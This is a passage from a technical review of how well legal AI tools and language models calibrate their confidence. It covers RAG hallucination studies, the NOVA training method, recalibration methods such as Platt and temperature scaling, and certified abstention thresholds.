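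*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) instead tested people working with the tools, in a randomized trial with 127 law students from the Universities of Michigan and Minnesota (Law Quadrangle, 2025). Each student completed six tasks, such as a legal memo or an email to a client: two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a RAG tool from vLex. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial with GPT-4, had found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality, although students worked faster.

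vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) says that work done with Vincent AI contained far fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and fewer than the students' unaided work. This is the seller's own account. The students could also correct the tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the result describes the tool and its user together. It can't be compared with the rates that Magesh and colleagues found in unedited answers.

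### Whether commercial tools are overconfident

Overconfidence in these commercial tools is an inference from wrong answers that sounded certain and from general experiments on RAG. Magesh and colleagues did not measure calibration. They collected no confidence scores and did not repeat questions to see whether the answers agreed. Vals AI's rubric and the trial's grades measure the quality of the work, which isn't enough to calculate calibration either.

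The wording of the wrong answers supports the inference. The researchers pasted each question into the commercial tools with no instruction about tone, and many of the false answers they reproduce state the law without qualification. The comparison is less informative for GPT-4 because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would have caused some of its assertiveness.

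Expressing doubt does not always make an answer better. In an answer about retaliation claims under the Family and Medical Leave Act, Lexis+ AI said that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled how strong the causal link must be between an employee's protected activity and the employer's action, and it listed courts on both sides. A recent Eleventh Circuit decision had settled the question, and the conflicting cases were older lower-court rulings. The tool expressed doubt because it had given all the cases equal weight, so its doubt did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

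The tools also display signs of reliability that have little to do with whether an answer is correct. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion cases. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a favorable symbol in LexisNexis's system for tracking how later courts treat a case. The symbol was accurate for *Reynolds*, but the answer depended on an older case described in *Reynolds*, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

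LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, so an outside researcher who wanted ten more samples for each of the 202 questions would have to enter 2,020 queries by hand. A vendor could measure calibration far more easily on its own systems.

### What bad passages do to stated confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied stated confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four general-knowledge sets: StrategyQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and Bamboogle. For each question, a search program retrieved three Wikipedia passages, and the model reasoned about them, answered and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers ran the test with both BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever, which compares embeddings. The table gives averages over the four question sets.

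| Model | ECE, keywords | ECE, embeddings | AUROC, keywords | AUROC, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.423 | 0.571 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.680 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.448 | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 |

(The paper's text gives 0.542 for the last model, which matches neither figure in its own table.)

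Every average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4, and the confidence scores were only slightly to moderately better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The ECE depended heavily on the questions, ranging from 0.167 to 0.270 on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no answers, and from 0.566 to 0.760 on Bamboogle. The table has no results for the same models without retrieved passages, so these results don't show that retrieval made calibration worse.

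Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test to isolate the effect of bad passages. They gave two of the models a passage that contained the correct answer, then repeated the questions with the same passage and two more written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages either supported a wrong answer, discussed the topic without answering the question, or were unrelated to it. The table shows the changes on Natural Questions and Bamboogle compared with the correct passage alone, listing Llama 3.1 8B first and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B second.

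| Added passages | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | About the same | Up 31.6% and 35.1% | Down 9.1% and 16.1% |
| Related but unhelpful | Higher | Higher | Down 4.6% and 10.7% |
| Irrelevant | Higher | Moderately higher | Down 8.6% and 15.7% |

It isn't clear whether 31.6% means that the ECE rose by about a third or by 0.316, because Liu and colleagues use percentages in both senses elsewhere. Either way, the ECE rose, probably because the contradictory passages led the models to more wrong answers while their stated confidence stayed about the same. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so if confidence stays level, a rise in ECE means that accuracy fell.

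Unhelpful passages made the models more confident, even though they added no support for any answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger amount of information created a false sense of certainty. In a RAG tool, retrieving more passages "to be safe" could therefore raise the model's confidence without giving it better evidence.

### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the problem by training the models to follow three rules. If the passages contradict one another, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without them. If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them. If none of the passages helps, it should again answer from its own knowledge.

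They built the training data from HotpotQA questions in four steps:

1. They assembled groups of passages that were contradictory, mostly unhelpful but with one correct passage, or entirely unhelpful.
2. The model wrote several responses to each question. In each, it judged every passage and the group as a whole, then gave an answer and a confidence score.
3. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules. From the rest, they kept the response with the lowest Brier score, which favors high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones.
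4. They balanced the three kinds of passage group and fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 of its own responses.

The next table compares the average ECE of the trained models with three alternatives: an ordinary prompt, a prompt that states the rules, and training on the answers and confidence scores without the reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | Training without reasoning | NOVA |
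|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 |

NOVA lowered ECE by 0.109 on average and raised the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73. Stating the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieved about half of that reduction in ECE, but the average AUROC fell slightly, to 0.64. Training on scores alone made both DeepSeek models worse, which suggests they needed to learn how to judge the passages as well as which numbers to write.

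The improvement also appeared under other conditions. It was somewhat smaller, at 0.080, when the models received five passages instead of three. With passages that Contriever retrieved from Wikipedia, the average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. But the trained models are still badly calibrated. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ECE above 0.25 is considered unsatisfactory, and all four NOVA results in the table exceed that threshold.

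### How far the results apply to law

The four models are much smaller than those behind leading commercial products, so an ECE of 0.4 can't be used as an estimate for a legal tool. Liu and colleagues also tested only short answers, and they list legal RAG among the specialized uses where NOVA remains untested. The finding most likely to apply to legal tools is that models don't lower their confidence enough when their sources conflict, because legal searches routinely return conflicting sources, such as an overruled decision and the case that overruled it, or a dissent and the majority opinion.

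NOVA's remedy is less likely to carry over to law. In the controlled test, a contradictory passage was false, and the model couldn't tell from the question which passage to trust. In law, both passages may be genuine, and a lawyer can usually resolve the conflict from the court and the date. A model that follows NOVA's first rule would set the sources aside and answer from memory, as the models in Dahl and colleagues' study did, and they were wrong most of the time. Legal tools would do better to work out which authority controls and lower confidence only if the conflict remains. NOVA's second rule also needs care, because a case from another circuit doesn't bind the court but may still help persuade it.

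### Scoring a RAG answer with a separate predictor

Developers don't have to rely on the confidence a model states. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, calculate one score for the retrieved passages and another for the answer.

Geissler and colleagues filter passages by the relevance score that the search program gives each one. Using questions whose correct source they know, they find the score that 90% of the correct passages reach, and the filter then discards any passage that scores lower. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that about 90% of correct passages will get through for new questions too, if those questions resemble the old ones. Geissler and colleagues sometimes describe the guarantee as a 90% chance that a passage that gets through is correct, but the threshold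 doesn't ensure that. If 90 of 100 correct passages and 60 of 100 wrong ones get through, only 60% of the remaining passages are correct.

Whether the filter helped or did harm depended on how well the search worked. On a set of expert questions, the share of answers that a judge model found consistent rose from 53.0% to 59.5% with the filter. On one of two sets about financial reports, where the search often failed to find the right source, the share fell from 65.3% to 49.7%.

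On the set of contract questions, which is closer to legal work, consistency rose from 51.6% to 57.1%. But the filter kept all ten passages for about 95% of these questions and none for the rest, so it changed the model's input for only about one question in 20. That is barely enough to produce a gain of 5.5 points, and some of the gain may be due to chance. A passage in this set also counted as correct if it came from the right document, even if it didn't contain the relevant clause.

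To score the answer, the researchers use the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The procedure has four steps:

1. As Llama 3 8B writes an answer, the software records how much attention the model pays to each retrieved passage.
2. It compares this with the attention on the context and on the answer so far, and averages the result over the answer. The ratio is higher when the model draws more on the passage.
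3. GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer in a training set is consistent.
4. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learns which patterns of attention go with consistent answers. For a new answer, it produces a score from 0 to 1.

The best AUROC on new questions was 0.77. Geissler and colleagues describe this as a 77% chance of detecting an inconsistent answer, but the detection rate depends on where the user sets the cutoff. Predictors performed worse on datasets they had not been trained on, so a legal tool would probably need its own training answers.

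A version that also included attention to the question and the system prompt reached 0.82, but Geissler and colleagues recommend the version based only on the passages because they suspect the other one partly learned which subjects are difficult, such as finance. That information could improve an average score, but it wouldn't help a lawyer choose between two answers on the same subject. The researchers report only how well the scores rank answers, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being correct.

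In legal use, the predictor could give a high score to an accurate summary of an overruled case, because it estimates only whether an answer is consistent with its sources. It also requires access to the model's attention, which customers of a closed model don't have. Vendors may not have it either, since in 2024 Westlaw's tool appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.

A legal tool can calculate a score without attention by checking its citations. Faria and colleagues do this for questions about Bangladesh's labor statute. Their trust score for a claim is

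0.35 × validity + 0.25 × fidelity + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × stated confidence

Validity is the share of cited sections that are among those retrieved, fidelity is the share of quotations that match the statute word for word, and provenance rates how the search found the sections. A claim that cites a retrieved section, quotes it exactly, and has a provenance of 0.9 and a stated confidence of 0.95 gets a trust score of 0.97. If the stated confidence were only 0.2, the trust score would still be 0.82, so the formula limits how much an overconfident model can raise the score.

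But the score would also be 0.97 if the model had quoted the section correctly and misunderstood it, as Westlaw's tool did with *Bragg*. Faria and colleagues have another model look for missing evidence and contradictions, but the formula doesn't include its findings. The practical meaning of the trust score therefore depends on comparing it with claims that someone has checked. When Faria and colleagues set the cutoff this way, the system's false-accept rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept.

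## How post-hoc recalibration works and where it falls short

Post-hoc recalibration adjusts the confidence score for each answer without changing the model or the answer. When Dahl and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's scores on their legal questions, they reduced calibration error by more than 80%, but GPT-4's answers were wrong as often as before.

### Fitting a rule and testing it

The procedure has five steps:

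1. The evaluator collects answers to the kind of question the model will face, with a confidence score for each.
2. Someone marks each answer right or wrong against an outside record.
3. The evaluator splits the marked answers into two parts at random and uses one part to fit a rule that turns each score into a new one.
4. The evaluator applies the rule to the other part and checks the new scores against the marks.
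5. If the new scores match accuracy well enough, the evaluator applies the rule to new answers, which nobody has marked.

The separate test in step 4 is needed because a rule can fit chance patterns in the answers used to make it. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. They fitted the rule on half the questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on that half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the other.

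The two halves gave almost the same result, so the rule had not overfitted. The remaining error of 0.09, which was just as large on the answers used for fitting, probably arose because the rule was too simple to capture how accuracy really varies with score. Hao and colleagues expect recalibrated scores to stay reliable on new data of the same kind, but this test can't support a wider claim because it used random halves of one question set.

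### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both of these methods work on the log-odds of a score c:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.5, positive for higher scores and negative for lower ones. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, and a score of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.20. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a score, so σ(2.20) is 0.9.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, T:

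new score = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope, a, and adds an intercept, b:

new score = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Temperature scaling is therefore Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. Software usually finds these numbers by minimizing the log loss over the marked answers. The loss is −ln(new score) for a right answer and −ln(1 − new score) for a wrong one. For example, a wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 if its new score is 0.99 and 0.9 if its new score is 0.6. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule.

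John Platt published Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier. Researchers usually credit temperature scaling to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

The 100 legal answers from the earlier ECE example show how the methods differ. Of the 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 36 (60%) were right. Of the 40 with a confidence of 0.5, 16 (40%) were right.

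| Scores | First 60 answers | Other 40 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.298 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling, T ≈ 5.42 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.244 | 0.60 |
| Platt scaling, a ≈ 0.37, b ≈ −0.41 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so it corrects the first group but can't change the second, whose confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Platt scaling also has an intercept that shifts every answer's log-odds, so it can lower both groups' confidence to match their real accuracy.

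For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores toward 0.5, including low ones. At a temperature of 5.42, a score of 0.1 would rise to 0.4.

This is a serious limit in law, where many of the tested models were wrong most of the time. GPT-4 named the right author for only about 20% of Supreme Court opinions. If an answer with a 20% chance of being correct has a score of 0.9, temperature scaling can lower the score to just above 0.5 at best, while Platt scaling can lower it to 0.2. If the model had given a wrong answer a suitably low score, temperature scaling would raise that score.

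The limit applies when the evaluator has a single score per answer, as with stated confidence. If the software can read a probability for every option, it can apply the temperature to all of them, which pulls them toward an even split instead of toward 0.5. In the earlier example about the nineteenth-century opinion, this lowered the probability of Justice Story from 0.6 to 0.47.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

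Temperature scaling and Platt scaling assume that a smooth curve of a certain shape connects the old scores to the new ones. Histogram binning avoids this assumption by sorting the marked answers into bins by score and replacing every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy. If 50 marked answers have scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and 20 of them are right, every later answer in that range gets a score of 0.4.

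Isotonic regression groups answers by their original confidence scores and gives each group a new score equal to its accuracy. It chooses the groups from the data and makes sure that new scores never fall as the original scores rise. Suppose that answers scored 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are right 30%, 50% and 40% of the time, with 50 answers at each score. Accuracy drops between 0.7 and 0.9, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a new score of 0.45, their average accuracy.

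This flexibility requires more marked answers, because each group's new score depends only on the answers in that group. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided both methods because they tend to overfit on test sets of the usual size in software engineering. Legal test sets can be just as small. Splitting half of the 202 questions that Magesh and colleagues used into ten bins would leave only about ten answers in each.

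### Errors and rankings stay the same

All 48 wrong answers in the example are still wrong after recalibration, but the number of right answers the user expects falls from 74 to 52, the actual number. A lawyer who had decided to rely on any answer scored above 0.8 would have accepted 60 answers with the original scores, 24 of them wrong. With the corrected scores, the lawyer would accept none.

Recalibration doesn't make it easier to find the wrong answers. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.60. Isotonic regression can create ties, and histogram binning can swap two bins if the one with the higher scores is less accurate. But no rule based only on the score can separate answers that started with the same score, so the 24 wrong answers at 0.9 will always get the same new score as the 36 right ones.

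Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give an extreme example. They had trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding it for right answers, and it then stated very high confidence whether or not it was right. They fitted a temperature to its stated confidence on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, and the best value was about 47.9. The formula gives these new scores:

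| Stated confidence | New score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.62 |

The new scores are more realistic. Answers originally scored at 100% confidence were right 66.6% of the time in the validation set, fairly close to their new score of 0.62. But Luo and colleagues wanted a group of answers with at least 75% accuracy, and no cutoff could produce one because the correction left the same answers at the top of the list.

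The jump between 95% and 100% is partly an artifact. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software has to cap it slightly below 1. The published range of new scores, 0.38 to 0.62, is consistent with a cap about one ten-billionth below 1. With a cap of 0.999, a temperature of about 14 would have produced the same 0.62, so the temperature of 47.9 is a poor measure of how overconfident the model was. Measuring confidence by agreement between sampled replies has the same problem whenever all the replies match, which is common for an overconfident model.

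### Rescaling the 2024 legal scores

In their appendix, Dahl and colleagues rescaled the sampling agreement of all four models. The table gives the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) before and after rescaling. The last column is a simple average of the rescaled results for each task and court level when the prompt included examples. It excludes the small set of overruled cases.

| Model | Pooled ECE before | Pooled ECE after | Average over tasks and courts after |
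|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 | 0.004, without one outlier |

Rescaling nearly reversed the models' ranking by pooled calibration error. PaLM 2 had the lowest error before rescaling, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the lowest afterward. A model's original ECE is therefore a poor predictor of how well calibrated its scores can become. GPT-4's overconfidence was large but regular enough for a simple rule to remove most of it.

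Llama 2 improved the most because the rule compressed all its scores to between 0 and 0.3. Dahl and colleagues describe the rescaled model as not confident in any of its answers and treat this as a limitation. The low scores are nonetheless accurate, since about 88% of Llama 2's answers were wrong, but a lawyer can do little with them except distrust every answer. The other three models still had noticeable errors between 0.2 and 0.4.

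Dahl and colleagues call the method temperature scaling in the section's heading and Platt scaling in its text. They probably used Platt scaling, because many of Llama 2's original scores were close to 1, and temperature scaling could not have brought those below 0.5, let alone below 0.3.

A model can have a low ECE on a task and still get most answers wrong. When GPT-4 identified who wrote Supreme Court opinions, with examples in the prompt, rescaling reduced its ECE from 0.454 to 0.003, but it was still wrong 79.9% of the time. Its rescaled scores averaged about 0.2, which matched its accuracy, but the results don't show whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones.

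Rescaling clearly failed for Llama 2 on the district court cases. The model answered that almost none of them existed, and its ECE on this task was 0.996 even after rescaling. At the other two court levels, where its answers were almost the same, the error fell to zero. The most likely explanation is that the fitting software failed in this one instance, perhaps because it had too few correct answers to work with.

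The difference between the last two columns suggests that the pooled results come from one rule per model, and the task results from a separate rule for each task. If the pooled results also used a separate rule for each task, pooling the answers should not have raised the error, because errors in opposite directions would cancel, yet the pooled error is about five to ten times the average. A single rule removed most of GPT-4's error, but the remaining error came largely from differences between tasks.

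The appendix describes no separate test set, so the rescaled figures may come from the same answers used to fit the rules. If so, the results would look only slightly better than they should, because only two numbers were fitted to thousands of answers. A more important limitation is that none of these figures measures how a rule fitted on one kind of case performs on another. The replication materials are public, so other researchers could test this.

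### One rule or several

Newer comparisons support the basic method. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to Llama-3.3-70B. Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but has a third fitted number, so it can bend the curve differently for high and low scores. They fitted each method on one set of questions and tested it on others from the same source. All four methods substantially reduced calibration error when the scores were based on token probabilities.

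Nikas and colleagues also compared recalibration with more complicated ways to improve confidence scores. Across their seven models, fine-tuning often produced improvements that recalibration had not. But steering, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs, kept its advantage on their main measure in only one model after they recalibrated the scores. For the other six, developers could have used recalibration instead. Researchers who propose a new method should therefore compare it with a recalibrated model, because recalibration, which fits only two numbers, may achieve the same improvement over raw scores.

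One of their question sets, AmbigQA, also shows that a fitted rule depends on how the answers were marked. Its questions are open-ended, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. By that standard, 42.6% of the original model's answers were correct, although its average word-overlap score was higher, at 0.554. A rule fitted to these marks estimates the chance of an exact match, which may be lower than the chance that the answer is true. Similarly, if the marker of legal answers checks only the conclusions, the rule estimates the chance that a conclusion is correct and doesn't account for errors in the citations.

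All of these methods use one rule for every answer. Lin and colleagues questioned this for code revision, where a model repairs or improves existing software. Their alternative, local Platt scaling, works in three steps:

1. The software groups the marked examples by similarity, using embeddings.
2. It fits a separate slope and intercept for each group.
3. It assigns each new example to the closest group and applies that group's rule.

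In a comparison on 14 models, local scaling gave better calibration than ordinary Platt scaling, especially when the models revised code in response to reviewers' comments. The improvement was smaller when they fixed bugs and security flaws.

A legal tool could group questions by court, area of law or type of task. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time for the Supreme Court and 40% of the time for district courts, and that the marked set has equal numbers of each. A single rule would give all of them 0.6. The average error would be zero, but scores would be 0.2 too low for the Supreme Court and 0.2 too high for district courts. The tool would be overconfident for a lawyer who practiced only in district courts, despite its excellent published ECE. Separate rules for each group would fix this, but each rule would need its own marked answers.

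### When the model or the questions change

A fitted rule stays valid as long as answers with a given score are right as often as they were in the marked set. A new model version can raise or lower that rate. If a vendor replaced the model in the example with one whose scores of 0.9 and 0.5 were accurate, the old Platt rule would still lower them to 0.6 and 0.4. With the same mix of answers, the ECE would be 0.22, as large as the error the rule had removed, but now due to underconfidence. This could happen in practice, since Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench and a rule fitted to an overconfident predecessor would have made its scores worse.

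Even small changes to a tool can stop a recalibration rule from working. How often a model's sampled answers agree depends on the temperature setting, so a rule fitted at one setting doesn't work at another. In a tool that searches for sources, a new search program or a larger document collection could also change the relation between confidence score and accuracy. Outside evaluators may not know when a tool has changed. Lexis+ AI's responses were changing while Magesh and colleagues were testing it.

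Using the same model for another court or jurisdiction changes the questions it has to answer. Among the courts of appeals, Dahl and colleagues found that the models did best on cases from the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and worst on those from the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider highly influential. A developer therefore can't safely assume that models know prominent courts best.

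A recalibration rule can still work on harder questions if the model's scores fall along with its accuracy, but its corrected scores will be too high if the model's scores don't fall far enough. Suppose a firm fits the Platt rule to the 100 answers and then asks harder questions, so that accuracy drops from 52% to 30%. If the distribution of scores stays the same among right answers and among wrong answers, those scored 0.9 are now right 37% of the time and those scored 0.5 are right 21% of the time. The rule still converts these scores to 0.6 and 0.4, which are far too high. The ECE is 0.21, though it would be 0.42 without the rule, so the old correction still helps. The firm could fix the rule by lowering its intercept from −0.41 to −1.33, but it would have to mark a sample of the new answers to find that value.

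Recalibration would fail more completely on the test with invented cases. GPT-3.5 confirmed that nearly every district court case existed, whether it was real or invented, so a rule fitted to the real cases would not lower its scores for the invented ones. Lawyers are especially likely to ask whether a case exists when they suspect it doesn't, and the rule would be badly wrong for those questions.

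Most tests of post-hoc rules use the same kind of question for fitting and testing, so there is little direct evidence on how well the rules work when the subject changes. In a related experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a model to state accurate confidence. Its ECE was 0.05 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.23 on six other question sets. That model learned its correction in training, but a rule fitted afterward is no better at detecting that the questions have changed.

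### Small samples and long answers

Legal answers are expensive to mark, so evaluators will often have too few marked answers to measure accuracy precisely. In the simple example, 36 of the 60 answers given with 0.9 confidence were right, so the 95% range for their true accuracy runs from about 0.47 to 0.72. For the 40 answers given with 0.5 confidence, it runs from about 0.26 to 0.56. The ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't be sure that the answers with higher confidence are more accurate. To know the accuracy at one confidence level to within five percentage points, an evaluator would need to mark nearly 400 answers at that level.

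Results at the top of the confidence range are especially unreliable because they may be based on few answers. Luo and colleagues chose a confidence cutoff for one of their models on a validation set, where 81.0% of the answers above it were correct. On the test set, 72.2% were correct, below their target of 75%. These percentages correspond to about 17 correct answers out of 21 and 13 out of 18, so chance alone could easily explain the drop.

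The marks can also be wrong, and even Magesh and colleagues' markers disagreed on some answers. If one mark in ten were wrong at random, answers that were right 90% of the time would be marked right only 82% of the time. A rule fitted to those marks would make good answers look less reliable than they were and very poor ones look more reliable.

Long answers create a different problem, because one score has to cover many statements. Developers often use the average token probability, which hides doubt about a single important detail. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, 99 of them with a probability of 0.99 and one, in the page number of a citation, with a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.98, almost the same as for an answer with no doubtful tokens, and no recalibration rule applied to that average can recover the difference. For code revision, Lin and colleagues found that the lowest token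 probability, 0.2 in this example, was the best score to recalibrate. A single wrong token can ruin a program or a citation. But in ordinary prose a low probability may only mean that several words would have done equally well, so the result may not hold for a legal memo.

Scoring each claim separately would give a lawyer more information, but someone would have to label each claim in the fitting set as right or wrong. Multiplying the claim scores to get a score for the whole answer works only if the errors are independent, and errors may occur together, for instance when every claim depends on the same case. An evaluator who needs a score for the whole answer therefore has to fit and test a rule for whole answers.

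### What the need for recalibration means in practice

Dahl and colleagues conclude that models struggle to gauge their certainty "without post-hoc recalibration." Their results support the claim that the raw scores were not probabilities, and that someone with thousands of marked answers could bring them much closer to probabilities for those models and those questions. The results do not establish that recalibration would make the models ready for legal work.

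Few users can recalibrate a model's confidence scores themselves. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question normally sees no score and has no marked answers to correct one with. If the score is sampling agreement, each new question also needs ten more replies, even after the rule is fitted. A vendor is much better placed, because it can pay lawyers to mark answers, repeat questions automatically, and refit the rule before it releases a new version.

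Even then, recalibration can show which answers deserve less checking only if the original scores separate right answers from wrong ones well. Otherwise, the corrected scores will all lie close to the model's overall accuracy. In the example they are 0.6 and 0.4, and for Llama 2 none is above 0.3. A lawyer who sees scores like these learns that every answer needs checking, which is useful to know about a tool that sounds certain but saves no work.

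A vendor that displays "80%" beside a legal answer should therefore publish which model version and kinds of question it tested to get that number, how many answers it graded, and whether it counted a wrong citation as an error. It should report the AUROC as well as the ECE.

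## Abstention, error guarantees and training as alternatives

Users with well-calibrated scores still have to decide which answers to accept. Software can decide for them by withholding every answer that scores below a threshold, and some statistical methods add a guarantee about how often the remaining answers will be wrong. Developers who control the model can instead train it to state its confidence accurately, or have software reword its answers to match a corrected score.

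### Answering fewer questions to make fewer errors

Coverage is the share of questions that a tool still answers after withholding answers with confidence scores below the threshold. Suppose a tool with perfectly calibrated scores gives 30 answers at 0.9, 30 at 0.7, 20 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.3.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
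| None | 100% | 36 | 36% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 22 | 27.5% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 12 | 20% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 10% | 37 |

Lowering the error rate from 36% to 10% means withholding 70 of the tool's 100 answers, including 37 right ones. The number of right answers withheld depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the tool could give all 64 right answers and no wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay near 36% at any threshold.

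Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that a correction doesn't change the available combinations of coverage and error rate if it preserves the ranking of all answers by confidence, as Platt scaling normally does. Isotonic regression can remove some of these combinations by merging confidence levels. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct levels from about 20 to about five.

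### Certified deferral

A low error rate on a small set of marked answers may be luck. Shen allows for this with the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method for estimating proportions. For a given threshold, let n be the number of marked answers that reach it and k the number of errors among them. The bound is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would still occur with probability at least δ, which Shen sets at 5%.

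With no errors, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), so 30 correct answers out of 30 give a bound of 9.5%. A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that did well by chance, so Shen divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, the same 30 correct answers give a bound of 16.2%.

The certificate guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that the true error rate among accepted answers is no higher than the bound. This holds if new questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the marked ones.

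Shen tested the stated confidence of 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen used 200 marked questions to look for a threshold with a bound of 20% or less, then tested it on other questions from the same set.

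| Model and questions | Left unanswered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 56.4% | 14.2% |
| The other 19 combinations | 100% | No answers |

With a maximum error rate of 10%, no combination qualified, even though Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.1% of the science questions it answered. If 8% of its marked answers were wrong, bringing the upper bound on its error rate below 10% would have required more than 500 marked answers, even with a single threshold fixed in advance.

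A model can also fail to get a certificate even when it is accurate enough. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science test questions correctly, so it could have answered all of them and stayed well under the 20% error limit. It probably got more of its 200 marked questions wrong than usual, by chance.

Thresholds did not carry over from one question set to the other. With a threshold chosen to keep errors within 20% on the science questions, Llama3.1-8B answered 95.9% of the TruthfulQA questions and got about half of them wrong. All five models that Shen tested this way had error rates above 20%.

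In law, the number of marked answers needed would be a serious obstacle. Even if a tool correctly answered all 202 questions that Magesh and colleagues wrote, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.5% with a single threshold. To certify an error rate below 1%, a firm would need about 300 marked answers with no mistakes.

### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

Withholding a whole answer because of one doubtful detail wastes the rest of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims. Their method has six steps:

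1. GPT-4 answers a set of questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The software samples five more answers to each question at temperature 1 and counts how many of them contain each claim. That count is the claim's score, and GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties.
3. People mark every claim as supported or not.
4. For each answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all the unsupported claims.
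5. It sorts these cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks one according to the accuracy target. With 50 answers and a target of 80%, it picks the 41st.
6. For a new question, it removes every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new answer.

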